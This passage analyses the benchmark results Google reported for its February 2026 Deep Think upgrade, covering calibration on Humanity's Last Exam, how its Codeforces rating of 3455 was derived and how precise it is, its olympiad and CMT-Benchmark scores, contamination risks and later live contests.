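The exam also measures calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. To calculate the calibration error, testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share it got right:

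√(Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*)(*c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²).

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i*, *N* is the total, *c*ᵢ is the group's average confidence and *a*ᵢ is its accuracy. A model with 90% confidence on every question and 48% accuracy would have an error of 42 points.

Early models did badly on this measure. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89 points, which means it was almost always wrong and almost always sure of itself. GPT-5 had an error of 50. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 56 points on the original questions, GPT-5.2 had 45 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 40. The corrections reduced these to 49, 36 and 32, so part of the apparent overconfidence was confidence in correct answers that had been marked wrong.

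Neither Google's announcement nor its evaluation document gives a calibration error for Deep Think, although the exam's standard prompt includes a request for the confidence figures needed to calculate it. The omission matters for a product sold to researchers. The upgrade scored 48.4%, so slightly more than half of its answers were marked wrong, and a scientist would want to know whether its confidence helps to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's results are not encouraging, but they come from an older base model without parallel reasoning. Comparing several chains of reasoning could improve Deep Think's calibration, or it could raise the model's confidence in a mistake that all the chains share.

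### Where the exam stands in late 2026

Newer models have overtaken the upgrade. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 49.8% without tools and 57.9% with them, and Claude Mythos 5 at 59.0% and 64.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was behind the upgrade, at 41.4% and 52.2%. In September, a comparison by the software company Vellum ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first, at 60.9% and 65.0%, but listed no score for OpenAI's Sol model.

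Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, but there has been at least one outside check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5 at 53%, although the model refused 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 got about 58% of the other questions right, close to the 57.8% that Vellum lists.

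The exam still distinguishes between models when they work without tools. Fable 5.1 leads the February upgrade by 12.5 points, about nine standard errors, and even its 3.1-point lead over Fable 5 is probably real. With tools, Anthropic's best models can no longer be separated. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 all score between 63.6% and 65.0%, a range that chance could easily produce.

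That plateau is about 20 points below the ceiling implied by the organisers' error rate, and about 9 below the one implied by Alibaba's changes. The remaining questions may be very hard, or more of the reference answers may be wrong than the organisers estimate. Because all five models come from one company, they may also share gaps in knowledge or limits in their search tools.

The organisers planned for this stage with HLE-Rolling, a version they intend to update with corrections and new questions as models approach the limit set by errors. By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original exam under "Legacy Evaluations" and used a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

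## The Codeforces rating of 3455

Google reported a Codeforces rating of 3455 for the February upgrade, 943 points above Gemini 3 Pro. The rating is based on problems from Codeforces programming contests, most of which last two or three hours. Contestants write a short program for each problem, and the site runs it on hidden tests. A program passes only if it gives the right output on every test within limits on time and memory.

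Colouring Game, a problem that Zheng, Cheng and colleagues analyse in *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), is an example of what the contests demand. Alice and Bob take turns on a row of up to 500,000 red and blue cells. On her turn, Alice paints two neighbouring cells white, at least one of which must be red. Bob does the same, but at least one of his cells must be blue. Whoever can't move loses, and the program has one second to work out who wins if both play perfectly.

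No program could try every possible game in that time. The solver has to notice that the player with more cells of their own colour always wins. If the numbers are equal, the outcome depends only on the lengths of the stretches in which the colours alternate, and past a certain length the results repeat every 34 cells. With these facts, the solver can write the program in about twenty lines.

### How people earn their ratings

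Codeforces adapted the Elo system, which rates chess players one game at a time, to contests with many entrants. In *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015), MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, explained that the difference between two people's ratings gives the chance that one will place above the other. A 200-point lead means a chance of about 75%, and a 400-point lead about 90%.

Before a contest, the site adds up these chances to get each person's expected place. Afterwards, it takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places and finds the rating that would give that mean as the expected place. It then moves the person's rating halfway towards that figure. A small correction keeps ratings from inflating over time.

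Before one round in 2015, for example, the contestant Petr had a rating of 3029 and an expected place of about 10.7. If Petr had come third, the geometric mean would have been √(10.7 × 3), or about 5.7. Petr's rating would then have moved halfway to the rating of a contestant with an expected place of 5.7.

A contestant's place depends on speed as well as the number of problems solved. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that contestants receive penalties for the minutes they take and for wrong submissions before a correct one. Two people who solve the same problems can therefore finish far apart.

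### From solved problems to a rating

Codeforces also rates its problems, on the same scale as people. A contestant whose rating equals a problem's has an even chance of solving it. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, use this to rate models that have never entered a contest. They assume that a solver rated *r* solves a problem rated *d* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400)).

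For a problem rated 3000 and a solver rated 3455, the exponent is −455/400, or about −1.14, and the probability of a solution is about 93%. For Gemini 3 Pro, rated 2512, the exponent is 1.22 and the probability is about 6%. For Claude Opus 4.6, rated 2352, the probability is about 2%.

To rate a solver, testers use the formula to find the value of *r* that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. With one attempt per problem, this is the rating at which the predicted number of problems solved equals the actual number.

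Suppose a test has five problems rated 2000, three rated 3000 and two rated 3500, and a model solves eight of the ten. A model rated 3200 would be expected to solve about 7.6, and one rated 3290 almost exactly eight, so the model's rating is 3290. If it had solved one more problem, its rating would have been about 3540. If it had solved all ten, the method would give no finite rating, because a higher rating would always fit better. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming at the start that the rating is probably within several hundred points of 3100.

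### How Google measured Deep Think

Google DeepMind ran the test itself, using the 222 problems rated above 1500 from all the Codeforces contests held between April and October 2025. The ratings came from clist.by, a contest-listing site that calculates its own difficulty ratings, rather than from Codeforces. Deep Think had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so it couldn't run its programs to check for mistakes.

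The source of the problem ratings matters because the formula uses only the difference between a problem's rating and the contestant's. If clist.by rated every problem 100 points higher than Codeforces does, a fit to the same solutions would raise Deep Think's rating by 100 points. Dropping the easiest problems could also raise it slightly, because a careless mistake on an easy problem lowers a fitted rating as much as a failure on a hard one.

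Google hasn't explained how it calculated the rating from the solutions, or said whether it submitted the programs to Codeforces or tested them on its own computers. Google DeepMind's later product page labels the result "No tools, Elo" and gives no further detail.

Google may have estimated the rating from the problems' ratings, as Zhou and colleagues did, or from the rank Deep Think would have earned in each contest, as OpenAI did for its o3 model. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI found the rating that best explained o3's ranks, given the human entrants' ratings. OpenAI also checked that this method reproduced people's known ratings, but Google has published no such check. Google probably used problem ratings, since working out contest ranks would normally require results on the easy problems too.

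GPT-5.2 was left out of the comparison because of timeouts at Cloudflare, a company whose network relays traffic to other companies' servers. Such relays often close a connection that carries no data for too long, which is likely to happen when a model reasons for many minutes before it replies. The missing score is therefore not evidence of how well GPT-5.2 programs. Rating it only on the replies that arrived could have inflated its score, because the hardest problems usually take the longest.

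### How precise the rating is

Google gave no margin of error. For a rating fitted to problem ratings, the approximate standard error is

400 / (ln 10 × √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*))),

where *p* is the solver's chance of solving each problem. A problem rated close to the solver's own level has a *p* near one half and contributes 0.25 to the sum. A problem rated 2500 contributes only about 0.004 for a solver rated 3455, because such a solver would almost certainly succeed. Most of the 222 problems may therefore have had little influence on the precision of the result.

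Google hasn't published the problems' ratings, so outsiders can't calculate the rating's standard error. If 20 of the problems were rated near 3455 and the rest were much easier, the standard error would be about 78 points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 3300 to 3610.

Zhou and colleagues tested their system on 73 Codeforces problems rated from about 2000 to 3100, and it solved 70. That gave a rating of 3256, with a 95% interval from 3049 to 3655. The interval is wide because the system failed only three problems and none was rated much above 3100, so the results could barely distinguish a very strong solver from an even stronger one.

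Ratings based on places in the standings have problems too, since they can change with the contest, the run and the order of submissions. Zheng, Dong and colleagues tested five models from 2025 and found that DeepSeek v3.1 scored 2070 in second-division contests but 948 in the easier fourth division. Repeating the same eight contests changed MiniMax-M2's average by 349 points, though Kimi K2's changed by only 29. When a model made several attempts at a problem, submitting the failures first could lower its rating by up to 394 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a model from Nvidia performed above 2600 in one contest and below 1000 in another, where it failed every problem despite eight attempts at each.

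Google avoided some of this variation by using seven months of contests and a single attempt, so there was no order of submissions to choose. All these models were also much weaker than Deep Think. But the same model can get very different ratings under different methods. DeepSeek-R1's rating fell from 2029 in its first report to 1530 in a later one. A gap of 50 or 100 points between two companies' ratings therefore means very little, but Deep Think's lead of more than 900 points over Gemini 3 Pro is too large to dismiss this way.

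### How 3455 compares with people

According to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026), a rating of 2400 puts a contestant in the top 1% of active participants, and 2700 puts them above about 99.9%. Gemini 3 Pro was already at the top 1% level, and the upgrade's rating is among those of the best few people in the world.

Seven people were rated above 3455 on Codeforces after a contest on 30 April 2026, from Benq at 3792 to Radewoosh at 3461. The number may have been slightly different when Google released the upgrade eleven weeks earlier, because ratings change after every contest and Radewoosh was only six points above Deep Think. If Deep Think's rating were a true human rating, Deep Think would have about a 13% chance of placing above Benq in a contest.

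Deep Think didn't earn its rating in contests. *Solvita* (2026), which presents a programming agent, distinguishes its own estimated rating from an official one. An official rating depends on the site's updates after each round and on its eligibility rules. Google's test had no live opponents, and its published method mentions neither a contest clock nor penalties for slow answers.

Deep Think probably benefited from having no contest time limit. A problem's rating reflects how often people solve it during a contest, and some fail because they run out of time. A person with a whole day for each problem would solve more of them and score above their contest rating on this measure. The rating of 3455 therefore means that Deep Think solved problems about as often as a person with that rating would during a contest, which is not the same as matching that person's result in one.

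Deep Think also had a disadvantage: it had to get each program right the first time without running it, while people can run their programs, test them on examples and submit again after a failure. Its rating could therefore understate how well it would do with a normal programmer's tools.

Contamination could have raised the score, since the problems had been public for four to ten months. Zhou and colleagues consider contamination unlikely for contests after August 2025, because these took place after the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind the upgrade. But Google's set also includes earlier contests. A knowledge cutoff also applies to the main body of training text, and developers often train models on programming problems later.

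### Independent tests

LiveCodeBench Pro deals with contamination by collecting problems from Codeforces and the leading student contests while the contests are taking place, before anyone has posted solutions. In June 2025, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the best model they tested, had a rating of 2116 and solved none of the problems rated above 3000. OpenAI's models had reportedly passed 2700 on Codeforces when they could use tools such as a terminal and a search engine, so the rating fell by almost 600 points on an independent test without tools.

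Deep Think lost much less. Zhou and colleagues report that it scored 411 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro on LiveCodeBench Pro. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887, which puts Deep Think at about 3300, roughly 150 points below Google's figure. The choice of problems could easily explain that difference. A rating of 3300 would still be extraordinary for a person, though too low for the top ten in the April ranking.

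The 411-point gap also suggests roughly how much Deep Think adds in programming, which can't be worked out from Google's own results. If the gap were the same on Google's problems, Deep Think would account for a little under half of the gain over Gemini 3 Pro, and the new base model for the rest. On ARC-AGI-2, Deep Think accounted for only about a seventh of the gain.

Zhou and colleagues obtained a similar improvement of 405 points by having Gemini 3.1 Pro write 20 programs for each problem, compare them in pairs and rewrite the better ones. A single attempt solved 80% of their 73 Codeforces problems, and the program the system chose was correct on 96%. The system had no access to the hidden test results. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the method lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 54.3%, with the largest drops outside mathematics and science. Programming may therefore suit this kind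 of search unusually well, because a model can often spot the flaw that makes a program wrong.

### Live contests

Models have also worked on new problems within contest time limits, which gives better evidence for comparing them with people. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. The 2025 finals had 12 problems and gave no partial credit, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). The top four teams won gold.

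Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems, including Problem C, which no university team solved. It would have ranked second among the university teams. According to Willison (2025), the model competed remotely under the organisers' guidance, started ten minutes after the students and had the same five-hour limit.

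OpenAI did better and solved all 12 problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that an official ICPC judge evaluated its programs alongside the teams' entries. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the last and hardest one after nine submissions. Willison adds that OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access.

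Google's ICPC result doesn't share the 3455 rating's uncertainty about leaked problems or missing time limits. But Google achieved it with a special version of an older system and didn't disclose the computing budget, so the result can't confirm the February rating. It does make a very high rating for a newer Deep Think more believable.

In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan for elite programmers, which OpenAI sponsored. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and no person solved problems C or E. The system needed about three hours and several attempts to solve D, and solved E later still. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion,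 said that the team couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier, about a month before the Deep Think upgrade.

Nvidia followed with a test on the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students. Ficek and colleagues ran their system on the 2026 problems before the organisers had published them, and kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 points out of 600. The best student scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. The organisers didn't supervise the run, so the result is unofficial.

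The Nvidia system relied heavily on feedback. The IOI allows 50 submissions per problem and awards partial scores, so the system submitted ten programs at a time and used the scores to improve the next batch. A general version of the model scored 304 on the 2025 problems with a single attempt and 502 after five rounds. Deep Think received no such feedback in Google's Codeforces test, so its rating is hard to compare with these later contest results.

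By late 2026, the best systems had outscored every human entrant on the AtCoder and IOI problems, and some older programming tests had become too easy to show which system was better. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first with 90.5% on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard for an easier test than LiveCodeBench Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without Deep Think, was two points behind. Vals AI has since archived the test.

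## Olympiad and theoretical physics results

Google also tested the February upgrade on the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which are yearly contests for school students, and on CMT-Benchmark, a set of theoretical physics problems. Google claimed "gold-medal level" performance on the mathematics olympiad and on the "written sections" of the physics and chemistry olympiads.

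The table converts Deep Think's olympiad scores into contest points and compares them with the students' scores. The physics and chemistry rows cover only the theory papers.

| Contest (2025) | Score (%) | Points | Lowest score of a gold medallist | Best student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.5 | 34.2 of 42 | 35 | 42 |
| Physics, theory | 87.7 | 26.3 of 30 | 19.4 | 29.2 |
| Chemistry, theory | 82.8 | 49.7 of 60 | 39.35 | 57.09 |

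Deep Think scored well above the lowest gold medallist on the physics and chemistry exams, but its average in mathematics was just below the gold-medal cutoff.

### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, split over two sessions of four and a half hours. Contestants must write full proofs, so a correct answer with a gap in the argument loses marks. Google ran Deep Think four times on the 2025 problems, and independent experts marked its solutions against reference solutions. Because humans did the marking, the grading is better than for Google's other olympiad results.

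According to the IMO's official results, the 2025 cutoffs were 35 points for gold and 28 for silver. Of the 630 contestants, 72 won gold, 46 of them with exactly 35 points, the score for five complete solutions. A score of 34 earned silver, as would Deep Think's average score.

Google hasn't said what it meant by "gold-medal level", but its 81.5% figure implies that one, two or three of Deep Think's four runs reached the 35-point gold line. The figure works out to 137 of a possible 168 points across the four runs. Four scores of 34 would total only 136, so at least one run must have scored 35 or more. Four scores of 35 would total 140, so at least one must have fallen short.

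This assumes that the experts gave whole points, as olympiad markers do. The other models' scores also fit this assumption. GPT-5.2's 71.4% is an average of 30 points, a silver-medal score, and Gemini 3 Pro's 14.3% is an average of six points, fewer than one complete solution earns.

Google's phrase is therefore fair if it means that Deep Think can produce a gold-medal paper, but not if it means that it does so every time.

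### The official gold of July 2025

Google's official result at the same olympiad came from an earlier, specialised version of Deep Think. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points. It read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit. A year earlier, Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems had scored 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the computation took two to three days.

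Google prepared the 2025 version specially for this kind of problem. Like the internal version Google used for research, it had extra training on proofs and a collection of worked solutions. Google also added general hints about IMO problems to the model's instructions. Google's evaluation document mentions no such preparation for the February upgrade.

IMO coordinators marked the July solutions by the same criteria as the students' and certified them as complete and correct. They did not check the model or how Google had run it, so Google is the only source for the claims that the model kept to the time limit and had no human help. The problems were new, which rules out contamination by the official solutions. For the February test, by contrast, Google organised the marking itself, and the problems had been public for seven months.

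The version available to subscribers did improve. In August 2025, it reached only bronze level (19 to 27 points) on these problems in Google's own tests. Six months later, the subscription version averaged about 34 points, almost as many as the specialised system had scored.

### Physics

The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) has a five-hour theory exam and a five-hour experimental exam. The three theory problems are worth a total of 30 points and the two experimental problems 20, according to *Physics Supernova* (2025), which describes an AI agent for physics problems. In 2025, the 37 highest-scoring of the 406 contestants won gold. The top score was 43.2 out of 50, according to Physics Today's *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad* (2025).

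Medals depend on the combined theory and laboratory score, so the theory exam has no official gold cutoff. *HiPhO* (2025), a collection of physics olympiad exams for testing AI, uses the lowest theory score of any gold medallist. *Physics Supernova* gives that score as 19.4, while *P1-VL* (2026), which presents an open model for physics problems, uses 19.7. This standard is lenient because a gold medallist with a weak theory score must have made up for it in the laboratory. If the 37 golds had gone to the 37 highest theory scores, the cutoff would have been 20.8.

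Google gave Deep Think the theory problems eight times, and it averaged 26.3 points. That is well above either line and above the gold medallists' median of 22.8, but below the best student's 29.2.

The other models in Google's comparison also reached the gold-medal standard on the theory paper. Gemini 3 Pro's score works out at 22.9 points, Claude Opus 4.6's at 21.5 and GPT-5.2's at 21.2. Since leading models could generally reach that standard in February 2026, Deep Think's lead of more than three points over the next-best model is stronger evidence for the upgrade than its gold-medal score.

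### Chemistry

The International Chemistry Olympiad (IChO), which had 354 contestants in 2025 (Singapore Ministry of Education, 2025), includes a laboratory exam that Deep Think did not take. The organisers' 2026 protocol allots up to 60 points for theory and 40 for practical work, and the 2025 scores fit the same weighting. Google ran Deep Think eight times on all nine theory problems, and its average of 82.8% equals about 49.7 of the 100 available points.

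The final score list from IChO (2025) shows that only 15 students scored higher than Deep Think on theory. The lowest theory score among gold medallists was 39.35. If the 40 gold medals had been awarded on theory alone, the cutoff would have been 42.96. Deep Think easily exceeded both scores, but GPT-5.2, at 43.2 points, barely exceeded the higher one, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 41.8, exceeded only the lower one.

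*ChemLabs on ChemO* (2025), which tested an earlier chemistry agent on the same exam paper, treated the medal cutoffs as confidential and estimated one from the 2021 contest. The average score that year was 43.91 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 24.26. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 10% begins 1.28 standard deviations above the average, at about 75. Deep Think would have passed that cutoff too, though the 2025 list shows that the estimate was too high for that year.

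The lowest total that won gold was 71.15. With 49.7 points from theory, Deep Think would have needed another 21.5 from the practical exam, a little over half of the marks available. Even the lowest practical score among the gold medallists, 24.16, would have been enough. The theory score alone would have won bronze.

Deep Think can't do the practical part because it has no body or laboratory equipment. Students in the 2025 physics contest, for example, built balances to measure the Earth's magnetic field. A system that only reads and writes might describe such an experiment very well, but the contest also gives marks for carrying it out. Google's wording, "written sections", is accurate, but leaving it out of a headline would overstate the result, because Deep Think never attempted the practical two-fifths of each contest.

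### Gemini as the judge

For physics and chemistry, Google had Gemini compare each answer with a reference solution. Independent experts then confirmed that Deep Think's work was at gold-medal level. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether the experts checked the percentages or how many of the eight runs they read.

Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, argues that language models are good at recognising a correct final answer but can't accurately grade the steps of a difficult solution, even with the official marking scheme. This matters for physics olympiads, which give many small marks for steps. In a comparison in *HiPhO*, the marks from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Gemini model, did not accurately match those from human graders.

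Scores also depend on the rules given to the judge. According to Huang, *HiPhO* and several related studies give each sub-problem the higher of two marks, one for the final answer and one for the steps. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning therefore gets full marks. Google hasn't published its grading rule.

Gemini 3 Pro's score on the 2025 physics paper varied between tests, from 22.9 points in Google's to 25.2 in *P1-VL*. GPT-5.2 also scored higher in *P1-VL*, with 22.3 points against 21.2, although Google used a higher reasoning setting. The prompts and the treatment of figures may have differed as well as the marking, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. Still, the 2.3-point difference for Gemini 3 Pro is about two-thirds of Deep Think's lead over it in Google's table.

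A Gemini grader may also make the same errors as Deep Think and so accept a mistake that a person would notice. But Deep Think's scores cleared even the stricter gold line by about 5.5 points in physics and 6.7 in chemistry, so the grader would have had to inflate them by that much to change the medal result. Errors that large are unlikely, especially after experts looked at the work, which makes the medal claim more reliable than the exact percentages.

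### A perfect score on the physics paper

Three weeks after the upgrade, Huang reported that an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind Deep Think, took the same physics paper five times and scored 30 out of 30 each time. Huang marked all the solutions by hand. Google DeepMind supplied computing credits for the work.

The agent works through each problem one sub-problem at a time. For Problem 2, it writes four independent solutions to each part, merges them in pairs, and then merges the two results. At each merge, the model looks for errors in both solutions and writes a corrected one. Problems 1 and 3 require measurements from printed graphs. Gemini often makes mistakes when it reads these directly, so the agent can write a program that measures distances in pixels. It takes each measurement three times and uses the median.

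Merging helped by correcting sign errors in the drafts. One part of Problem 2 concerns the force on a mass that has moved from its starting point. In 5 of the 20 drafts, Gemini got the sign wrong, so that the force pulled the mass back instead of pushing it further away. In the next part, Gemini made a similar mistake in 5 of 20 drafts when copying the result. Huang suspects that Gemini was trained on too many problems about springs, where the force does pull back. Whenever a correct draft was merged with an incorrect one, the merged solution had the correct sign.

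If each draft has a one-in-four chance of being wrong and the drafts are independent, two drafts are both wrong one time in 16, and four are all wrong one time in 256. An agent with two drafts would then get through both parts about 88% of the time, close to Huang's rough estimate of 90% for a perfect score on the problem. This shows how parallel reasoning can help a model that is usually right but sometimes makes mistakes.

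Huang also found errors in the olympiad's own materials. One question shows how fast objects orbit a galaxy at different distances from its centre and asks for the mass of the central bulge. The question says that almost all the mass lies in the bulge. Outside it, the orbital speed *v* at distance *r* should therefore give the same mass everywhere, by the formula

*M* = *v*²*r*/*G*,

where *G* is the gravitational constant. But the printed curve falls too steeply, so the calculated mass shrinks as the distance grows. That is physically impossible in any spherical galaxy, because a larger sphere can't contain less mass than a smaller one inside it. A student who chose a point near the peak of the curve could read it accurately, apply the right formula and still get an answer outside the range the marking scheme accepts.

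In another question, one figure shows gas moving away from the Sun, but another shows the frequency shift of gas moving towards it. The official solution to a third question contains an algebra mistake, although its final number is right. Huang corrected the materials before testing the agent.

These errors affect few marks. The mass in the galaxy question, for example, carries 0.1 points. But a judge that compares answers with the official solution can mark correct physics as wrong, and Google doesn't say whether it used a corrected solution.

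The agent's 100% and Deep Think's 87.7% are not directly comparable. Huang cropped and split the figures to make them easier to read, built the agent with this exam paper in mind, and used different settings for different problems. Huang also marked somewhat generously, deducting no points for skipping small steps or for omitting two results that the marking scheme rewards but the question doesn't ask for. Google hasn't said how it presented the figures to Deep Think or whether the mode could use a measuring program. These differences could explain much of the gap, so the agent's result doesn't show that Deep Think is worse at reasoning about physics.

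### CMT-Benchmark

Condensed matter theory studies how large numbers of interacting particles produce effects such as magnetism and superconductivity. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 original problems in the field. The writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers from several countries, at universities including Cornell, Harvard, Stanford and Zurich. One of them, Michael Brenner, also works at Google Research. Each contributor wrote problems that a strong graduate student in their own group should be able to solve.

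One problem concerns tiny magnets arranged in a triangular grid at absolute zero. The solver must count the kinds of ripple in the magnets' directions that take almost no energy. The answer is one if neighbouring magnets tend to point the same way and three if they tend to point in opposite directions. In the second case, the three magnets on a triangle can't all point opposite to one another, so they settle into a more complicated pattern that allows more kinds of ripple.

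Other problems involve determining which numerical method will work for a given system, or which quantities stay constant in it. Answers may be numbers, formulas, choices from a list or expressions made of quantum operators, for which the order of multiplication matters. Pan and colleagues wrote software that checks whether two such expressions are equivalent, and they give no partial credit.

The problem writers could test their drafts on four models, three of them Gemini models, and revise the problems until the models failed, which lowered scores from the start. GPT-5 did best of the 17 models in the original study, with 30% on one attempt per problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14%. There were 18 problems that no model solved. Some models predicted a symmetry-breaking change in a system that lacked the relevant symmetry. When asked why a simulation is slow, models often cited the sign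 problem, a well-known difficulty, even where it didn't apply.

Google reported a score of 50.5% for the February upgrade, graded by Gemini. Most of the answers are short and definite, so the weaknesses of model grading matter less here than on the physics olympiad. The score's main limitation is that Google labels it pass@8 (at least one success in eight attempts), whereas most of Google's other scores are pass@1.

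Pass@8 says little about how often one answer will be right. At one extreme, Deep Think might solve 50.5% of the problems every time and the rest never. Its pass@1 would then also be 50.5%. At the other extreme, it might have the same small chance *p* on every problem. Setting

1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.505

gives *p* ≈ 0.084, or a pass@1 of about 8%. Any value in between is possible. A physicist who asks once could therefore get a correct answer about half the time or about one time in twelve, and the published score doesn't say which. It would be a mistake to set the 50.5% beside GPT-5's 30%, which is a pass@1 score.

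The pass@8 label may be wrong. With 50 problems, a single pass@8 measurement must be a multiple of 2%, and 50.5% isn't. But 50.5% is exactly 202 out of 400, and eight runs of 50 problems make 400 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro's 39.5% and GPT-5.2's 41.0% also fit a total of 400. Claude Opus 4.6's 17.1% doesn't, though it would fit seven runs. Google may have averaged eight single-attempt runs, as it did for physics and chemistry, and called the result pass@8. In that case the true pass@1 is 50.5%, at the top of the range. Averaging four pass@8 measurements could also produce the first three figures, so we can't tell from the arithmetic whether the label is wrong.

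Google says it scored all four models the same way, which makes the comparison fairer than the label suggests. But with 50 problems, each score has a standard error of about seven points. Deep Think's 9.5-point lead over GPT-5.2 is about one standard error of the difference and could easily be due to chance, while its 33-point lead over Opus is too large for that.

### Contamination and the 2026 contests

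The three olympiads took place in July 2025, and Pan and colleagues put the problems on Hugging Face that autumn. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, but Huang thinks this doesn't rule out contamination, because the cutoff doesn't cover problems that developers add in later training. Olympiad problems with full solutions are an obvious choice for such training. Huang thinks the risk is the same for Deep Think as for the perfect-scoring agent, since both use the same model.

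Gemini 3 Pro scored only 14.3% in mathematics, although Google released it four months after the olympiad, when the solutions were already public. This is weak evidence that Deep Think's score doesn't come from having seen the solutions in training. But Google had three more months to add training material before the February upgrade, and it hasn't published a check for whether the training data included the 2025 problems.

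Google's earlier models did well on new problems without leaked solutions. They won an official gold in mathematics, and *Physics Supernova* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 physics olympiad exam. Huang considers this the only evaluation on that exam with both human marking and no contamination. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.4 points by itself and 23.5 as part of an agent, both above the gold thresholds for theory. A similar or better result from the much stronger February upgrade is therefore believable even if it had never seen the exam.

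Newer systems attempted the problems from the 2026 mathematics olympiad, held in Shanghai in July. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its Celia system. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules banned human help and that the olympiad's organisers marked the work. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

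Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for all four. This is weaker evidence than the official marking because the report doesn't say who graded the proofs. None of these six systems was Deep Think, but their scores show how quickly the contest stopped being a hard test for AI. In February 2026, an average of 34 points was a headline result for Google, and by July models from several companies had reached the maximum on new problems.

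## The three research and engineering uses Google presented

In its February announcement, Google also described how three early testers used the upgraded Deep Think in their own work. A mathematician used it to check a paper, a laboratory to grow crystals, and an engineer to design parts. The accounts are only a few sentences long, and they are better evidence of what people might use the mode for than of how often it works.

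### A flaw in a mathematics paper

Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, had Deep Think review a highly technical paper. According to Google, it found a subtle logical flaw that human peer reviewers had missed. In its written account, Google doesn't name the paper or its authors, describe the flaw, or mention a correction. It also doesn't say who confirmed the flaw, though Carbone presumably could have.

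The only clue is on Google DeepMind's product page, which places the paper in high-energy physics and infinite-dimensional algebra, Carbone's own field. Physicists use Lie algebras to describe continuous symmetries, such as the rotations that leave a sphere looking the same. The Lie algebra for rotations in ordinary space needs only three basic elements, one for each axis. *Symmetries of Borcherds algebras* (Carbone, 2026) surveys a family of algebras that can need infinitely many basic elements. Richard Borcherds used one of them to prove a link between the Monster, an enormous finite group of symmetries, and a function from number theory. Related algebras appear as symmetries in some versions of string theory, a candidate for reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics.

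Borcherds algebras provide an example of how a flaw can get past a reviewer, though the paper Deep Think reviewed may not have been about them. In *A Magnus group construction for a class of Borcherds algebras*, Carbone and Jurisich (2026) build a group of symmetries for certain Borcherds algebras. Their method requires that no two generators of the type called imaginary commute. If someone applied the result to an algebra with even one commuting pair of imaginary generators, the proof would fail, although every calculation in it might look correct.

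Smaller mistakes are easy to make too. In one example, Carbone and Jurisich repeatedly apply one generator to another, numbered *j*, which produces a chain of 1 − *a* elements, where *a* is an entry in the algebra's defining matrix. The matrix gives *a* = 1 − *j*, so the chain has *j* elements, but they use *a* = −*j* and get *j* + 1. The error affects the example but not the general construction.

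A reviewer could fairly call either kind of mistake a flaw. Google's word "logical" suggests a gap in the reasoning, which could be anything from a one-line fix to an error that invalidates the main theorem. Without the paper, we can't tell how important Deep Think's discovery was.

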